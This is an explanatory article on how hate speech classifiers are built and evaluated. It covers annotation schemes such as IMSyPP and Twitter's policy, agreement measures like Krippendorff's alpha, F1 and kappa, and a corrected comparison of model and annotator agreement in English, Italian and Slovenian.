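# Automated Hate Speech Classifiers: Agreement with Human Annotators, Rare Violent Speech and the Limits of Text

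## What is a hate speech classifier, and where do its labels come from?

A hate speech classifier is a program that takes the text of a social media post and returns either a class, such as acceptable, offensive or violent, or a score that is higher for more hateful posts. Platforms use these classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and researchers use them to measure how much hate speech circulates and which accounts spread it.

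The classifier learns what counts as hateful from annotators, who read thousands of posts and assign each one to a class using written guidelines. Developers usually train the classifier on some of those labels and test it on the rest. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the classifier gave the annotators' label on 80% of the test posts. If the annotators used a narrow or muddled definition, accuracy is measured against labels with the same fault.

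Suppose someone comments "Harbour Party voters are sheep, every one of them" under a news video about a local election. A research group collects the comment along with a few million others, includes it in a sample of 50,000 and sends it to two annotators. The labels they can give it depend on the classes the group has chosen.

### The classes

IMSyPP, a European Union-funded project on monitoring online hate speech, used four classes for comments and tweets in English, Italian and Slovenian. Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*, define them as follows:

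- Acceptable posts contain nothing inappropriate, offensive or violent.
- Inappropriate posts contain obscene or vulgar terms but attack no specific target.
- Offensive posts contain offensive generalisations, contempt, dehumanisation or indirect offensive remarks.
- Violent posts threaten, indulge, desire or call for physical violence against a target. The class also takes in posts that call for, deny or glorify war crimes and crimes against humanity.

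The classes form a scale, so an annotator who calls a violent post acceptable makes a worse mistake than one who calls it offensive. For offensive and violent posts, the annotator also picks a target from a list that includes racism, sexism, the media, politicians and single individuals. The Harbour Party comment insults people of one political affiliation as a group, so it is offensive and its target is ideology. If the commenter had added "somebody should tip them all into the harbour", one annotator might have seen a desire for violence and another a tired joke.

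A different scheme starts from a platform's rules. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had annotators sort 540,000 tweets into hate, offensive and neutral, following Twitter's Hateful Conduct policy as of September 2022. Hate means content that promotes or incites violence against a protected group, or directly attacks one. The protected characteristics include race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation. Abuse and profanity aimed at anyone else count as offensive, and the remaining tweets are neutral. Two annotators then divided the hateful tweets into violent and non-violent.

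Those protected groups do not include party voters, so this scheme would label the Harbour Party comment offensive, with or without the harbour threat. So "offensive" means different things in the two schemes. Contempt for a religious group, for example, is offensive under IMSyPP but hateful under Twitter's policy.

Such choices change the measured rate of hate speech considerably. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, counted attacks on political groups as hate, such as "Greens are vermin". It found that 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, and political hate made up about two thirds of that. The 2026 audit used Twitter's narrower list and found that 0.25% of German tweets were hateful. The two samples are not identical, but the definition probably explains most of the gap.

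Platform rules can also be much more detailed than a three-class scheme. Facebook had 41 hate speech rules in November 2022, according to *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023). One of them bans offers of products or services that claim to change a person's sexual orientation. The researchers searched existing hate speech datasets for posts that broke this rule and found three.

None of these classes is a legal category. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues note in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) that hate speech in the legal sense typically means incitement to discriminatory hatred against a group that the law protects, while in everyday use the term covers all sorts of insults. IMSyPP's violent class is wider than legal incitement. It includes posts that wish for violence without calling on others to act, and the target may be a journalist or a neighbour rather than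 a protected group. Annotators also need not consider whether a post could disturb the peace. Slovenia's Penal Code, by contrast, has since a 2012 amendment excluded verbal outrage that contains no threat or abuse and cannot endanger law and order.

A post in the violent class may merit a lawyer's attention, but it is often not a strong legal case. *Legal Framework, Dataset and Annotation Schema for Socially Unacceptable Online Discourse Practices* (Fišer, Ljubešić and Erjavec, 2017) describes the categories of a Slovenian hotline for reporting online hate, which are one source of the IMSyPP classes. Only 3% of the texts the public reported met every criterion for potentially punishable hate speech. Another 13% met some of the criteria, for instance by spreading intolerance without promoting violence, and nearly half contained no problematic speech.

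### Annotators and their guidelines

For the Slovenian part of IMSyPP, ten annotators labelled 60,000 tweets, each tweet twice. The dataset's public record, by Kralj Novak, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2021), describes guidelines, a training session and an entry test that checked understanding and commitment. The work took four months and about 1,200 person-hours, or roughly 36 seconds per label, which is little time to judge a sarcastic tweet about an unfamiliar politician.

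The project monitored the annotators as they worked. It gave each of 90% of the tweets to two different people and the other 10% to the same person twice, to measure each annotator's consistency. Every pair of annotators shared about the same number of posts, so the organisers could compare any two of them and identify early anyone who systematically disagreed with the rest, whether through misunderstanding or inattention. For the YouTube comments, the organisers kept whole threads together, and the annotators read each comment in its conversation.

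*HateDay* used three annotators for each language or country. They first labelled practice batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Pay ranged from 5 to 24 dollars an hour, depending on country, education and experience. In the 2026 audit, the researchers also hid four posts with known labels in every batch of 2,500, and an annotator who missed any of them had to redo the batch.

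Annotators still disagree after all this, and projects handle their disagreements differently. Suppose one annotator marks the Harbour Party comment as offensive and the other marks it as acceptable. *HateDay* settled such cases by majority vote among its three annotators. IMSyPP kept both labels, an approach some authors call a "diamond standard", in contrast to the single "gold standard" label.

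The purpose of the annotation guidelines determines whether disagreement between annotators is a fault. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. Prescriptive guidelines set out one interpretation, which annotators are trained to apply. This suits a company that needs a classifier to enforce its policy. If annotators disagree, someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. Descriptive guidelines encourage annotators to use their own judgement, so the labels work like an opinion survey and disagreement shows that people's views differ.

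They tested the difference on 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition. Average agreement was 74% in the first group, 94% in the second and 73% in the third. The test was small and its posts came from an existing hate speech collection, but the gap between the second group and the other two is large. The results suggest that a short definition of hate speech does very little to increase agreement.

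*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, finds that small, hand-picked teams of annotators suit prescriptive guidelines, and that larger, more varied crowds suit descriptive ones. IMSyPP falls between the two, because it trained a small team on written guidelines, as a prescriptive project would, but kept the remaining disagreement as information. Some of that disagreement is real difference of opinion and some is error, and the labels alone don't distinguish the two.

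### Two ways to build the classifier

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned the patterns of a language from a large body of text. Developers add an output for each class and feed the network labelled posts. After each small batch, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to move its outputs closer to the annotators' labels. IMSyPP fine-tuned a separate model for each language, using BERT, a widely used pretrained model, for English and related models for Italian and Slovenian. Where two annotators had disagreed, the training data contained the post twice, once with each label, so the Harbour Party comment would pull the network towards both offensive and acceptable. *Multilingual Hate Speech Classifier for Social Media with Disagreement-Aware Training*, by Grigor, Evkoski and Kralj Novak, describes a later version that handles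 all three languages in a single network of 278 million weights, trained in three passes over about 160,000 labelled posts.

The trained network assigns any new post one number per class. For the Harbour Party comment, it might return 0.28 for acceptable, 0.02 for inappropriate, 0.69 for offensive and 0.01 for violent.

The alternative is to give a large language model, the kind of general-purpose text system behind chatbots, the post and written instructions. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the instructions contain no labelled examples. The instructions can be very short. In *HateDay*, the models received only the post and a request to classify it as "hateful" or "non-hateful", with no definition of either. The researchers ran each request three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score, so a tweet could score only 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. In the 2026 audit, the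 language model GPT-5.1 gave one verdict per tweet and no score.

Finely graded scores let a moderation team rank millions of posts and review the highest-scoring ones first, which yes-or-no answers do not allow. Instructions, however, are quick to change. If a platform adds a protected group to its policy, developers can rewrite a paragraph, whereas fine-tuning would require newly labelled posts. Both approaches still need annotators, because their labels are needed to measure how often the classifier is right.

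### Training samples, test samples and the basic measures

Hate speech is rare. The 2026 audit found that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. A class's share of all posts is called its prevalence. At these rates, 50,000 tweets drawn at random would contain about 145 hateful ones and a dozen violent ones, far too few for a network to learn from.

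So developers enrich the training set by searching for likely hate speech and sending a disproportionate amount of it to the annotators. IMSyPP used simple classifiers trained on older data to find such posts, and got about twice as much violent speech as a random sample would have held. Searching by keyword can skew the proportions much further. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, describes a well-known English dataset from 2017 whose makers searched Twitter for keywords from a hate speech list and then sampled tweets from the accounts that had used them. Annotators labelled 5.8% of these tweets hateful, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither.

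The test set should be a random sample, because performance on a set enriched with hate speech reveals little about performance on the mostly harmless posts that a classifier handles in use. IMSyPP drew its test posts at random, and from a later period than its training posts. Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* that the time gap keeps training material from leaking into the test. The gap also made the Slovenian test harder, since the later tweets were full of a new subject, Covid-19.

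A small test can illustrate the usual measures. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), a study that draws on popular posts from the social network Bluesky, used the language model GPT-4o to identify genuine hate speech and checked it on 133 hand-labelled posts, three of which were hateful. The model flagged two posts, one hateful and the other satire mocking Islamophobic reasoning.

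Precision is the share of flagged posts that really belong to the class, here one in two, or 0.50. Recall is the share of posts in the class that the classifier flags, here one in three, or 0.33. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 0.40. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 score by flagging everything, which would give perfect recall but very low precision. Accuracy, the share of all posts with the right label, was 97.7%. A program that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy, because it would also have been right on 130 of the 133 posts.

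When a classifier returns scores, someone must choose a threshold, the score at which a post is flagged. The Harbour Party comment scored 0.69 for the offensive class, so it goes to a moderator if the threshold is 0.5 but passes if it is 0.8. A higher threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, and a lower one does the reverse, so a single pair of precision and recall figures describes a classifier at only one threshold. Precision also depends on prevalence. At a fixed threshold, the rarer the class, the more harmless posts are wrongly flagged for every real case.

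## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 posts and mark each one as violent or non-violent. Both mark 5 posts as violent and 985 as non-violent. Of the other 10, each annotator marks a different 5 as violent. Their raw agreement, the share of posts on which their labels match, is 990 out of 1,000, or 0.99. But they agree on only 5 of the 15 posts that at least one of them marked as violent.

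### Why raw agreement misleads

Most of the matches are on posts that hardly anyone would call violent. Each annotator marks 1% of the posts as violent. If both kept to that rate but labeled posts at random, they would still agree on about 98% of them (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802). Their actual agreement, after reading the posts, is one percentage point higher.

Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describes a task in which 95% of the items belong to one class. Two annotators who each assign that class at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of the items, so annotators who agree on 90% do worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of classes. Annotators who pick labels evenly at random agree half the time with two classes and a third of the time with three, so a project with fewer classes will tend to report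 higher raw agreement even if its annotators are no better.

Accuracy has the same weakness, as the 133 Bluesky posts showed. In the present example, a program that labels every post non-violent differs from the first annotator on only 10 posts, so its accuracy is 0.99, the same as the second annotator's.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed alpha for content analysis, a field in which researchers have people sort newspaper articles, speeches and other material into categories. The formula compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

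alpha = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the labels had nothing to do with the posts. If the annotators never disagree, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. If they disagree as often as chance predicts, alpha is 0. Systematic disagreement makes alpha negative.

Both quantities come from a coincidence matrix, a table with one row and one column per class. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, enters every post twice, once in each order, because neither annotator serves as the reference for the other. A post that both annotators call violent adds 2 to the violent–violent cell. A split post adds 1 to the violent–non-violent cell and 1 to its mirror image. For the 1,000 posts this gives:

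| | Violent | Non-violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violent** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Non-violent** | 10 | 1,970 | 1,980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

The grand total is 2,000 because the matrix counts labels, and each post has two.

The disagreements are the off-diagonal entries, so Dₒ = 20 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0100. Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 2,000, without replacement, are one violent and one non-violent. They can come in either order, so Dₑ = 2 × (20 ÷ 2,000) × (1,980 ÷ 1,999) = 0.0198. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.0100 ÷ 0.0198, or about 0.50, which means the annotators disagreed about half as often as expected by chance.

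For the program that never answers "violent", the matrix has 0 in the violent–violent cell, 10 in each of the split cells and 1,980 in the remaining cell. The expected disagreement now almost equals the observed disagreement, so alpha is −0.005.

Chance agreement also matters when the classes are less lopsided. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers make yes-or-no judgements on ten items and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095.

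The matrix can handle any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped posts. For a post with *m* labels, each ordered pair of labels counts as 1 ÷ (*m* − 1), so the post adds *m* to the grand total. For example, if three annotators label a post violent, violent and non-violent, the six ordered pairs each count as one half and add 3 to the total. A post with a single label has no pairs and is left out. The matrix therefore suits projects such as IMSyPP, in which each of ten Slovenian annotators saw only part of the tweets.

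The calculation also works for self-agreement, with one person's two readings in place of two people's labels. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note for users of a text analysis program, calls self-agreement stability and distinguishes it from replicability, the agreement between people who work independently from the same instructions. It defines accuracy as a match with a trusted standard. Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but researchers rarely have such a standard, so Krippendorff recommends replicability. Nobody has such a standard for hate speech. Annotators who discuss difficult posts or settle them by consensus will agree more often, but their agreement no longer indicates what other people would do with the same guidelines.

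### Ordered classes

So far every disagreement has counted the same. That is the nominal version of alpha, and it suits classes with no order. IMSyPP's four classes run from acceptable through inappropriate and offensive to violent, so Kralj Novak and colleagues used the ordinal version, in which each disagreement carries a weight. If N(c, c′) is the entry in the matrix for classes c and c′, N(c) is the total for class c and N is the grand total, then:

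Dₒ = sum of N(c, c′) × δ²(c, c′) ÷ N

Dₑ = sum of N(c) × N(c′) × δ²(c, c′) ÷ (N × (N − 1))

Both sums run over all pairs of classes. The symbol δ stands for the difference between two classes. In the nominal version it is 1 for any two different classes. In the ordinal version it is:

δ(c, c′) = N(c) + … + N(c′) − (N(c) + N(c′)) ÷ 2

The first part adds up the totals of the two classes and every class between them. If all the labels are lined up from the mildest to the most hateful, the difference is the distance from the middle of one class's stretch to the middle of the other's.

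Suppose two annotators use the four classes on 100 posts. Of their 200 labels, 150 are acceptable, 10 inappropriate, 37 offensive and 3 violent. They agree on 79 posts and split on 21:

| Split between | Posts | δ | δ² | Posts × δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and inappropriate | 4 | 80 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| Acceptable and offensive | 14 | 103.5 | 10,712 | 149,972 |
| Acceptable and violent | 0 | 123.5 | 15,252 | 0 |
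| Inappropriate and offensive | 2 | 23.5 | 552 | 1,105 |
| Inappropriate and violent | 0 | 43.5 | 1,892 | 0 |
| Offensive and violent | 1 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

Ordinal alpha is 0.54 and nominal alpha is 0.48. One post split the annotators between offensive and violent. If the annotator who chose offensive had chosen acceptable instead, raw agreement would still be 0.79 and nominal alpha would fall slightly to 0.47, but ordinal alpha would fall to 0.49. That is a large drop for one post in a hundred, but a reasonable one, since one annotator would see nothing wrong with a post that the other reads as a threat.

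The weights in ordinal alpha depend on how common the classes are as well as on their order. Confusing acceptable with inappropriate, the next class, is penalised more than confusing inappropriate with violent, which are two steps apart, because the acceptable class is so common. Offensive and violent are close together at the far end of the scale, so the penalty for confusing them is very small. In the example, this confusion accounts for 400 of the 177,076 points of weighted disagreement, while splits between acceptable and offensive account for 85%. On data like these, annotators or a classifier can therefore reach a respectable ordinal alpha while barely distinguishing a threat from an insult.

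### Agreement on a single class

A separate score for the violent class closes that gap, and the F1 score can provide it. Precision and recall seem to require a reference, which two annotators lack, but F1 does not depend on which of them plays that part. Suppose the first annotator marks 20 posts as violent, the second marks 10, and 8 posts are on both lists. With the first as the reference, the second has a precision of 8 ÷ 10 and a recall of 8 ÷ 20. With the second as the reference, the two figures change places. Their harmonic mean is 0.53 either way, because it simplifies to:

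F1 = 2 × posts both marked ÷ (posts the first marked + posts the second marked)

Here that is 16 ÷ 30. In a coincidence matrix, the numerator is the violent–violent cell and the denominator is the violent total, so for any class:

F1(c) = N(c, c) ÷ N(c)

In words, F1 is the share of the labels in a class that the other annotator matched. In the 1,000-post example it is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.50. The same formula applies when a classifier takes the place of one annotator, so people and models can be scored on one scale:

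| Compared with the first annotator | Raw agreement or accuracy | F1 for violent | Nominal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Program that never answers "violent" | 0.99 | 0 | about 0 |

A classifier with an F1 of 0.50 on these posts would match the first annotator's violent labels as well as the second annotator does, though the same score would look poor against a hypothetical perfect reference. F1 does not show differences in strictness. In the example with 20 and 10 violent posts, only the separate precision and recall figures show that the second annotator is more reluctant to call a post violent.

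It is no coincidence that F1 and alpha are nearly equal in the table. Artstein and Poesio work out what happens when two annotators sort items into a common and a rare class and use the rare one equally often. Let *a* be the share of items that both put in the rare class, and *e* half the share on which they split. Chance-corrected agreement is then:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *e*) − *e* ÷ (1 − *a* − *e*)

The first fraction is the F1 score of the rare class, and the second is tiny when both shares are small. For the 1,000 posts, the result is 0.500 − 0.005 = 0.495. IMSyPP's Slovenian annotators had similarly close scores, with an alpha of 0.61 for violent against non-violent tweets and an F1 of 0.62 for the violent class.

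When nearly all the posts belong to one class, someone who paid no attention would label almost all of them correctly. This is why chance correction can give low scores to annotators whose labels are nearly all right, a common complaint about it. Whether annotators can distinguish the two classes is better judged by how they label the rare one.

F1 and alpha diverge for common classes because F1 does not correct for chance. Two people who each randomly label 75% of posts acceptable will get an F1 of about 0.75 for that class, so a score of 0.80 for acceptable posts is a weaker result than 0.60 for violent posts, which are rare. An F1 score should be compared with what other annotators achieve on the same class, not with scores for other classes.

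### Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa

Many hate speech datasets come with a kappa instead of an alpha. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed his kappa in 1960 for two annotators and unordered classes:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

This expresses the same idea as alpha in terms of agreement. For the 1,000 posts it gives (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) = 0.495, the same as alpha to three decimal places.

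Cohen's kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each annotator uses each label, whereas alpha pools everyone's labels. The difference shows when one annotator is much stricter than the other. Suppose one marks 20 of 100 posts as offensive, and the other marks the same 20 and 40 more. They agree on 60 posts. Kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.17.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, regard the higher figure as a defect, because a systematic difference between two people is evidence of unreliable labels and should not improve the score. Artstein and Poesio are more forgiving. They compare the annotators to an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who seldom agree but deserve more trust than two like-minded analysts when they recommend the same share. Still, they too recommend pooled measures such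 as alpha for testing whether other people would produce the same labels from the guidelines. I agree, because a hate speech project usually spreads its posts over many annotators. A post's label then depends partly on who happened to receive it, so the measure has to count differences in strictness as disagreement.

Fleiss' kappa extends the method to three or more annotators. For each post, it takes the share of annotator pairs whose labels match. If two people say offensive and one says acceptable, one of the three pairs matches. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it pools the annotators' labels, as alpha does, and on unordered classes the two are almost equal except in small samples. The choice of coefficient often matters little. In a study with 18 annotators, Artstein and Poesio found that pooling the annotators' label frequencies or keeping them separate never changed alpha before the third decimal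 place.

### How high is high enough?

Papers often describe these numbers in words. The usual bands come from a 1977 article by Landis and Koch and are popular in medical research. Agreement counts as slight up to 0.2, fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, substantial up to 0.8 and perfect, or almost perfect, above that.

The bands are conventions that don't depend on how the labels will be used or which version of the coefficient was calculated. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Most disagreements were one step apart. Nominal alpha was 0.48 and ordinal alpha was 0.76, so the same ratings showed "moderate" or "substantial" agreement depending on the difference function. "Moderate agreement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the coefficient, the classes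 and how common each class was.

Krippendorff's own thresholds are stricter. Artstein and Poesio report that in 1980 he proposed relying on data only when agreement is above 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. By 2004 he called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". In their own work, Artstein and Poesio also found that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality. However, they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose, and they mention useful datasets with agreement around 0.7. Agreement in hate speech projects is often below all these figures, and in IMSyPP it is about 0.6.

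How much low agreement matters depends on how the labels are used. Krippendorff wrote for researchers who draw conclusions directly from the labels, such as how much of a newspaper's coverage is hostile. For training classifiers, Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta (2008) in which agreement was a poor predictor of machine learning success. A model could learn from very noisy labels if the disagreements were random, but had trouble with fairly consistent labels if the disagreements followed a pattern. One annotator who always excuses insults to politicians may therefore do more damage than several careless ones. High agreement does not guarantee correct labels either, since annotators can share a prejudice.

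Comparing alpha with a threshold also requires a margin of error. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate it by bootstrapping: they repeatedly draw random samples from the existing pairs of labels and recalculate alpha each time. After 10,000 draws, the 95% interval for their ordinal alpha of 0.76 ran from 0.71 to 0.81. There was about a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.8 and about a 1% chance that it was below 0.7.

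The margin is much wider for rare classes, because a handful of posts decides the result. If the annotators of the 1,000 posts had agreed that 2 of the 10 disputed posts were violent, alpha would be 0.63. If they had instead disagreed on 2 of the 5 posts that they both called violent, it would be 0.33. The first value counts as "substantial" agreement and the second as "fair", although raw agreement is about 0.99 in both cases.

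Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that a sample should contain enough of each class for annotators to agree on it by chance at least five times. Two annotators who each call 1% of posts violent will agree by chance on one post in 10,000, so the rule, read literally, requires 50,000 posts. At the 0.025% prevalence of violent hate speech in the 2026 Twitter audit, it requires 80 million. Researchers can use fewer posts if they add likely violent ones to the sample, but that changes the class frequencies used to calculate expected disagreement, so the resulting alpha no longer describes agreement on ordinary traffic.

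## Which classifiers have matched their annotators, and on what test?

A classifier matches its annotators if it agrees with one of them about as often as they agree with each other. The most fully documented case is IMSyPP, which built classifiers for English, Italian and Slovenian. Its annotators labelled the test posts twice, so the researchers could use alpha, accuracy and F1 to measure agreement both between two people and between a person and a model.

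### The IMSyPP datasets and models

The three datasets in Kralj Novak and colleagues are similar in size:

| | Source | Training posts | Test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | YouTube comments on Covid-19 videos | 51,655 | 10,759 |
| Italian | YouTube comments on Covid-19 videos | 59,870 | 10,536 |
| Slovenian | Tweets on any subject | 50,000 | 10,000 |

All the YouTube comments date from the first five months of 2020, whereas the Slovenian tweets cover nearly three years.

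For Slovenian, Evkoski and colleagues compared three older statistical methods with two versions of BERT, one pretrained on many languages and one pretrained only on Croatian, Slovenian and English. They treated two classifiers as equivalent if their alphas differed by less than 0.01. Both versions of BERT clearly beat the older methods, and the three-language version clearly beat the many-language one, so the team used it for the rest of the study.

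Each test post has two labels, but the model gives only one. Kralj Novak and colleagues' formula for accuracy counts each label separately, so if one annotator called the Harbour Party comment offensive, the other called it acceptable and the model returned "offensive", the model would have one match and one miss. The Italian model's public description, *Hate Speech Classifier for Social Media Content in Italian Language*, gives a test set of 21,072 comments, exactly twice the real number, which is consistent with counting labels separately. The scores therefore measure agreement with the average annotator, which is the right comparison for agreement between two annotators. Kralj Novak and colleagues also write that their models agree with "at least one annotator" in over 80% of cases, but that would be an easier test, because the model would have two chances on every disputed post.

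These are the published results, with alpha first and accuracy second:

| | Self-agreement | Inter-annotator agreement | Model on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | not measured | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.83 |
| Italian | not measured | 0.59 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.84 |
| Slovenian | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.80 |

The Slovenian self-agreement figure comes from 5,981 tweets that the same person labelled twice. Annotators repeated their own label 88% of the time and matched a colleague's 79% of the time. The model agrees with an annotator about as well as a colleague does, but much less well than annotators agree with themselves.

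The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The Italian model labelled 82% of the collection's 1.27 million comments as acceptable. If the test set has a similar share of acceptable comments, a program that always answered "acceptable" would have an accuracy of about 0.82, compared with the model's 0.84. The model's alpha of 0.58 is better evidence that it has learned something.

### Did people and models label the same posts?

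The published comparison is flawed because it scores the annotators and the model on different mixtures of tweets. Evkoski and colleagues calculated inter-annotator agreement on the 53,831 training and test tweets combined. About five in six of those came from the training set, which the project had enriched with likely hate speech. The model's test scores come only from the random sample of 10,000 tweets.

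The Italian data show how much the mixture matters. Cinelli, Pelicon and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of online hate and misinformation*, used the same comments and reported the annotators' agreement on each set separately. In the training set, where every thread had at least 5% hateful comments according to an older classifier, alpha was 0.59 and accuracy 0.77. In the random test set, alpha was 0.56 and accuracy 0.82. A random sample contains more plainly harmless comments, and people seldom disagree about those, so accuracy rises. Chance agreement rises too, and here alpha fell. (This alpha is the interval version, which treats the four classes as evenly spaced numbers, so it differs slightly from the ordinal alpha in the table above.)

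Combining the two sets therefore makes annotators look worse on accuracy, and better on alpha, than they were on the test posts.

All three published comparisons have the flaw of calculating annotator agreement on the training and test sets combined. Evkoski and colleagues say so for Slovenian. For Italian, the annotators' scores on the two sets were 0.77 and 0.82, and their average, weighted by the size of the sets, is the published 0.78. *Multilingual Hate Speech Modeling by Leveraging Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, a 2024 follow-up by Grigor, Evkoski and Kralj Novak, members of the same group, calculates agreement on the test sets alone. It reports an annotator accuracy of 0.83 on the English test set, so the published 0.78 for English must include the training comments.

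The follow-up also makes a fair comparison possible:

| Alpha / accuracy | Annotators, training and test posts | Annotators, test posts only | 2022 model, test posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.83 |
| Italian | 0.59 / 0.78 | 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.84 |
| Slovenian | 0.60 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.80 |

After the correction, the English model's five-point lead in accuracy disappears, and so does the Slovenian model's shortfall in alpha. The remaining differences all favour the models, but none is larger than 0.02 in either measure. With 10,000 tweets, sampling error alone can move an accuracy of 0.80 by nearly 0.01 in either direction. The margin of error for Italian is probably wider, since the test comments came from only 151 video threads and comments in the same thread tend to be similar. The corrected figures still support the claim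 that the models match their annotators, but they are not evidence that the models are better.

It is less certain that the models match the annotators on the enriched posts, which contain more hate speech than a random sample. The researchers tested the models there by cross-validation, repeatedly training them on part of the training set and testing them on the rest. The Italian and Slovenian models did as well as the annotators, with alphas of 0.60 and 0.61. The English model had an alpha of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.75, while the published totals imply that the English annotators agreed on about 77% of the same comments. The English model therefore fell slightly short of the annotators on these posts, although it matched them on a random sample.

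Two other features of the test affect what parity means. The same ten people labelled the Slovenian training and test tweets, so the model was compared with the people whose labels it had learned from. A new team with the same guidelines might agree with it less. But on YouTube, the annotators could read the whole thread while the model had only the comment, which makes its result more impressive.

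### Parity class by class

Overall scores can conceal a weak class. These are the F1 scores from Kralj Novak and colleagues, with one row added from Cinelli and colleagues for the Italian annotators on the test comments alone:

| | Acceptable | Inappropriate | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| English annotators, all comments | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| English model, test comments | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
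| Italian annotators, all comments | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Italian annotators, test comments | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Italian model, test comments | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Slovenian annotators, self-agreement | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Slovenian annotators, all tweets | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Slovenian model, test tweets | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

On the test comments, the Italian model's F1 is 0.92 for acceptable comments and 0.58 for offensive ones, close to the annotators' 0.90 and 0.57. Compared with the annotators' scores on all comments, the model seems much better at acceptable comments and worse at offensive ones, but most of that difference comes from the mixture of posts. F1 for offensive comments falls for both people and the model when hateful material is rarer.

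The English model scored 0.69 on offensive comments and the annotators 0.75, a gap that may have the same explanation. If the English annotators' F1 dropped by as much as the Italian annotators' did, they would also be at about 0.69. That is a guess from another language, though, and the gap in the inappropriate class is just as large. Inappropriate comments are hard for everyone to classify, and even the Slovenian annotators matched only 62% of their own inappropriate labels on a second reading. The fourth class, violent posts, is the exception to parity, with the models scoring far below the annotators in all three languages.

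That exception hardly affects the overall scores, which depend almost entirely on how well a model separates acceptable posts from the rest. When Kralj Novak and colleagues merged inappropriate, offensive and violent posts into a single unacceptable class and recalculated alpha, the models' test scores were 0.60 for English, 0.59 for Italian and 0.57 for Slovenian, almost identical to the four-class scores. Overall parity therefore means that a model is about as good as an annotator at separating acceptable posts from unacceptable ones. Evkoski and colleagues used their model only for that purpose. They judged that it could not reliably identify inappropriate or violent tweets, so they merged the three classes before studying who posts hate speech on Slovenian Twitter.

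### One network for three languages

The 2024 follow-up replaced the three models with a single network, fine-tuned from XLM-R, a language model pretrained on many languages. Grigor and colleagues trained it in three ways to compare methods of handling disputed labels. The first version learned from both labels on every post. The second learned from each disputed post twice, once with each label, and from each agreed post once. The third left out the disputed posts, about 22% of the total.

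| Alpha / accuracy on the test sets | English | Italian | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.58 / 0.83 | 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.57 / 0.79 |
| Both labels on every post | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.79 |
| Disputed posts twice, agreed posts once | 0.50 / 0.76 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.77 |
| Agreed posts only | 0.58 / 0.81 | 0.58 / 0.83 | 0.55 / 0.79 |

Grigor and colleagues conclude that their multilingual models reach the annotators' level in every language. That conclusion is fair for Italian and nearly so for Slovenian. On English, the version they released, which was trained on both labels, has an accuracy three points below the annotators', a larger gap than sampling error is likely to explain.

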